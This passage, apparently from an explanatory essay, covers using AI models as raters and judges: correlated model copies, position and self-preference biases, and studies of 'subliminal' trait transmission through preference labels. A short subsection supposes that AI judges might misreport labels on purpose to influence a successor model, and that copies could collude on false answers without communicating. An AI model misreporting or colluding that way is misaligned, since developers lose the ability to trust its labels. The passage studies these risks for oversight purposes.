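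The actual loss is smaller, because ε₀ depends on the worst pair of items. If half of the items are good and the manager wants that half, the crowd returns a set in which 10% of the items are bad, 0.1 worse than the best set. This loss is permanent. All the raters have the same list of favourites, so the manager cannot use their own ratings to choose a better list.

### Copies of one model

A thousand accounts running the same model add a thousand rows to the rating matrix but only one opinion. This has the same effect as a Sybil attack, even if nobody intended one.

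If each of 1,000 people independently has a 60% chance of being reliable, the fraction of reliable raters, α, is almost certainly between 0.55 and 0.65. If 1,000 accounts all use one model that has a 60% chance of being reliable, α is 1 with probability 60% and 0 with probability 40%. The average α is the same in both cases, but the theorems require a guaranteed minimum, and the second case has no minimum above 0. Agreement among the accounts can't show whether α is 1 or 0, because the copies agree either way.

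A few trusted ratings can reveal it, but a manager who learns that the ratings are bad has no other camp to turn to.

Using several different models makes complete failure less likely. Suppose five models have 200 accounts each, and each model has a 60% chance of being reliable. If the models succeed or fail independently, there is a 99% chance that at least one is reliable. One reliable model makes α at least 0.2, which is enough for list decoding and trusted ratings to work. If there is a 40% chance that all five succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one reliable model falls to 83%.

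AI raters with different names may be the same model. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, which made up about a fifth of the test. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

α can also change from one kind of item to another. A model may be excellent on spelling and poor on Colombian law, whereas the theorems treat reliability as a property that a rater has for every item. On 51 of Kohli's 1,000 MNLI items, all nine models were wrong, so no choice among the models could have given the right answer.

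### Biases of AI judges

The order of the answers can systematically bias an AI judge. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), the judge agreed with people 63.0% of the time when the answer that people preferred came first and 69.3% when it came second. That judge favored the second answer, whereas Kohli's nine models favored the first, although they were told to ignore the order. Asking each question in both orders and discarding judgments that change removes most of this bias but doubles the number of queries.

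Other biases are harder to cancel. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) lists preferences for longer answers and for answers from the judge's own model family. Its comparison with online platforms found that the qualities AI judges predict will attract users don't always do so, possibly because the judges put too much weight on explicit logical presentation. User engagement is a doubtful measure of quality, so the comparison doesn't prove the judges wrong.

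Kim and colleagues studied what happens when one model, the judge, grades other models using its own answers as the answer key. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a weaker model gets 60 of those 80 right. The weaker model gets the other 20 questions wrong too, but on perhaps 12 of them it gives the same wrong answer as the judge. The judge therefore gives it a score of 72 instead of 60. A perfect model would score only 80, because the judge would mark it wrong on the 20 questions the judge itself got wrong. The gap between the two models shrinks from 40 points to 8. In their data, judges consistently overrated weaker models, often those from the same company most of all, and underrated stronger ones.

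Training on such judgments makes the problem worse. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* notes that reinforcement learning can amplify even small systematic biases, because it rewards whatever the judge overrates.

### Traits that pass through labels

A model trained on another model's output can also pick up traits that have nothing to do with the items, an effect called subliminal learning. In the original experiments, a "teacher" model instructed to love cats wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained only on those numbers then named cats as its favourite animal more often.

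Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether a judge can pass on a preference through its labels alone. The student model, Qwen 2.5 7B, had no special preference and wrote five number sequences for each prompt. The judge was a second copy of the same model. For each sequence, they calculated how much more likely the judge would be to write it if instructed to love a certain animal. They labeled the sequence with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected. Training on these pairs raised the student's preference for the animal, and training with the labels swapped lowered it. The effect was clear for cats and lions but weak for pandas. This procedure picks the most extreme pairs, and they only did preliminary tests with judges that state a choice in words, as most real judges do.

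In a newer experiment, Kim and Choi's *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), small student models wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables in groups of eight, and a judge with a favourite animal scored each list. Ordinary training on these scores then made the higher-scoring lists in each group more likely. Kim and Choi tried 48 combinations of student, judge, type of text and pair of animals, and excluded two because the students wrote too few valid lists. They found a reliable shift towards the judge's animal in 17 of the remaining 46.

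The shifts were small, typically changing the relative odds of the two animal names by about 7%. The animal the student named seemed to change in only two of the twelve combinations tested, which could be chance given the number of tests. Judges that favoured harsh or rude answers also shifted some students' descriptions of themselves, but moved the students' choices by at most one percentage point. In two combinations, the shift disappeared when Kim and Choi removed the part of the scores that differed between judges with different favourite animals and left the rest of the student's training unchanged.

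The shift also depended on the judge and student being the same model. No combination with a larger judge or a judge from another model family met the test for a reliable effect. A company can therefore reduce this risk by using an unrelated judge, although that judge may still share many of the student's factual mistakes.

There is also evidence that subliminal learning is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied students that learn from a teacher's number sequences. LoRA saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original model unchanged. The effect rose and then fell as the add-on grew, and vanished when they trained the whole model. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of answers when the prompt began with the same standard introduction as in training, but in only 13% without it. The untrained model did so in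 9%. These tests used a teacher's text rather than a judge's labels, so they don't refute the other two studies, but they give good reason to expect the effect to vary between training setups.

#### What this implies about deliberate misreporting

The researchers gave each of these judges a preference and calculated how likely it was to write certain texts, so none of the judges chose to misreport. The experiments don't show that a model would mislabel data on purpose to influence its successor, or that it could identify the labels that would do this.

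Checking labels for mistakes can miss an influence on the trained model. If an AI judge chooses between lists of random numbers, for example, a trusted rater would find nothing wrong with its choices, because no list is better than another. The theorems in this field guarantee that the recovered ratings are nearly correct, but not that a model trained on those ratings has no unwanted traits.

If a model were to misreport on purpose, its copies would be unusually effective colluders because they could arrive at the same false answers without communicating, whereas human colluders have to agree on them first.

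### Where trusted ratings come from

Experts are the most obvious source of labels for checking AI graders. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) describes HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics for grading the answers. HealthBench also measures how closely AI graders match physicians, so physicians spend their time checking the graders instead of grading every answer.

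An AI judge may save less expert time than this suggests. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and co-authors that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

A project can use fewer expert labels by asking experts only about items on which the AI judges disagree. In Kohli's MNLI test, the nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those. If experts labeled the other 681 correctly, the final labels would be 97.1% accurate, up from 72.0%. But experts would still have to label about two-thirds of the items, and the 29 unanimous mistakes would go unnoticed. The crowd filter of Awasthi and colleagues would also miss the error if no reliable rater labeled an item correctly.

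Where tests exist, using them takes less work than rating. A program can be run against its tests, and a mathematics problem with a known answer is easy to mark. The result doesn't depend on who submitted the work, so α no longer matters. But a program can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests don't cover.

A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, so even a dishonest author can't get a false proof accepted unless the checker has a bug. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manager's question, which is often much easier than checking the proof. But few of the questions people ask a chatbot can be stated formally.

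### Items that nobody can judge

Sometimes no expert can judge an item and no test exists, for example when an AI system writes a research plan that is too advanced for its supervisors to judge. The manager then has no trusted ratings of whole items, so the methods for adversarial majorities can't identify which camp of raters to trust.

One reply is to break the judgment into parts that people can check. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on about 320 prompts. Experts had selected an average of about seven yes/no criteria per prompt, and an AI judge checked the model's answers against these criteria. If a judge has a 95% chance of being right on each of seven criteria, and its errors are independent, it gets all seven right on 70% of answers and makes at most one mistake on 96%.

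This depends on the criteria covering everything that matters. If a rubric for research plans has no question about whether the experiment could work, even perfect judges will give full marks to an impossible experiment. Every judge using that rubric makes the same mistake, so the error belongs in ε₀ and adding judges doesn't reduce it. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* found that rubric quality often mattered more than judge strength for matching human experts.

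Developers can also test the judge. *Reward Engine* (2026) tests a scoring method on counterexamples before using it, checks every repair against all earlier cases, and keeps the method fixed during use. These cases work like gold questions for the judge and catch the kinds of mistake that somebody has thought of.

A specialised AI judge may know more than the people who use it, but *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that medical judges remain grounded in human judgment, because they learn what to value from medical records, conversations and rubrics.

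The manager can sometimes wait for results instead, as in the reputation systems of Resnick and Sami and of Christiano. Forecasts and predictions about chemical reactions eventually turn out right or wrong, but the outcome of a research plan may take years to emerge and depend on much besides the plan.
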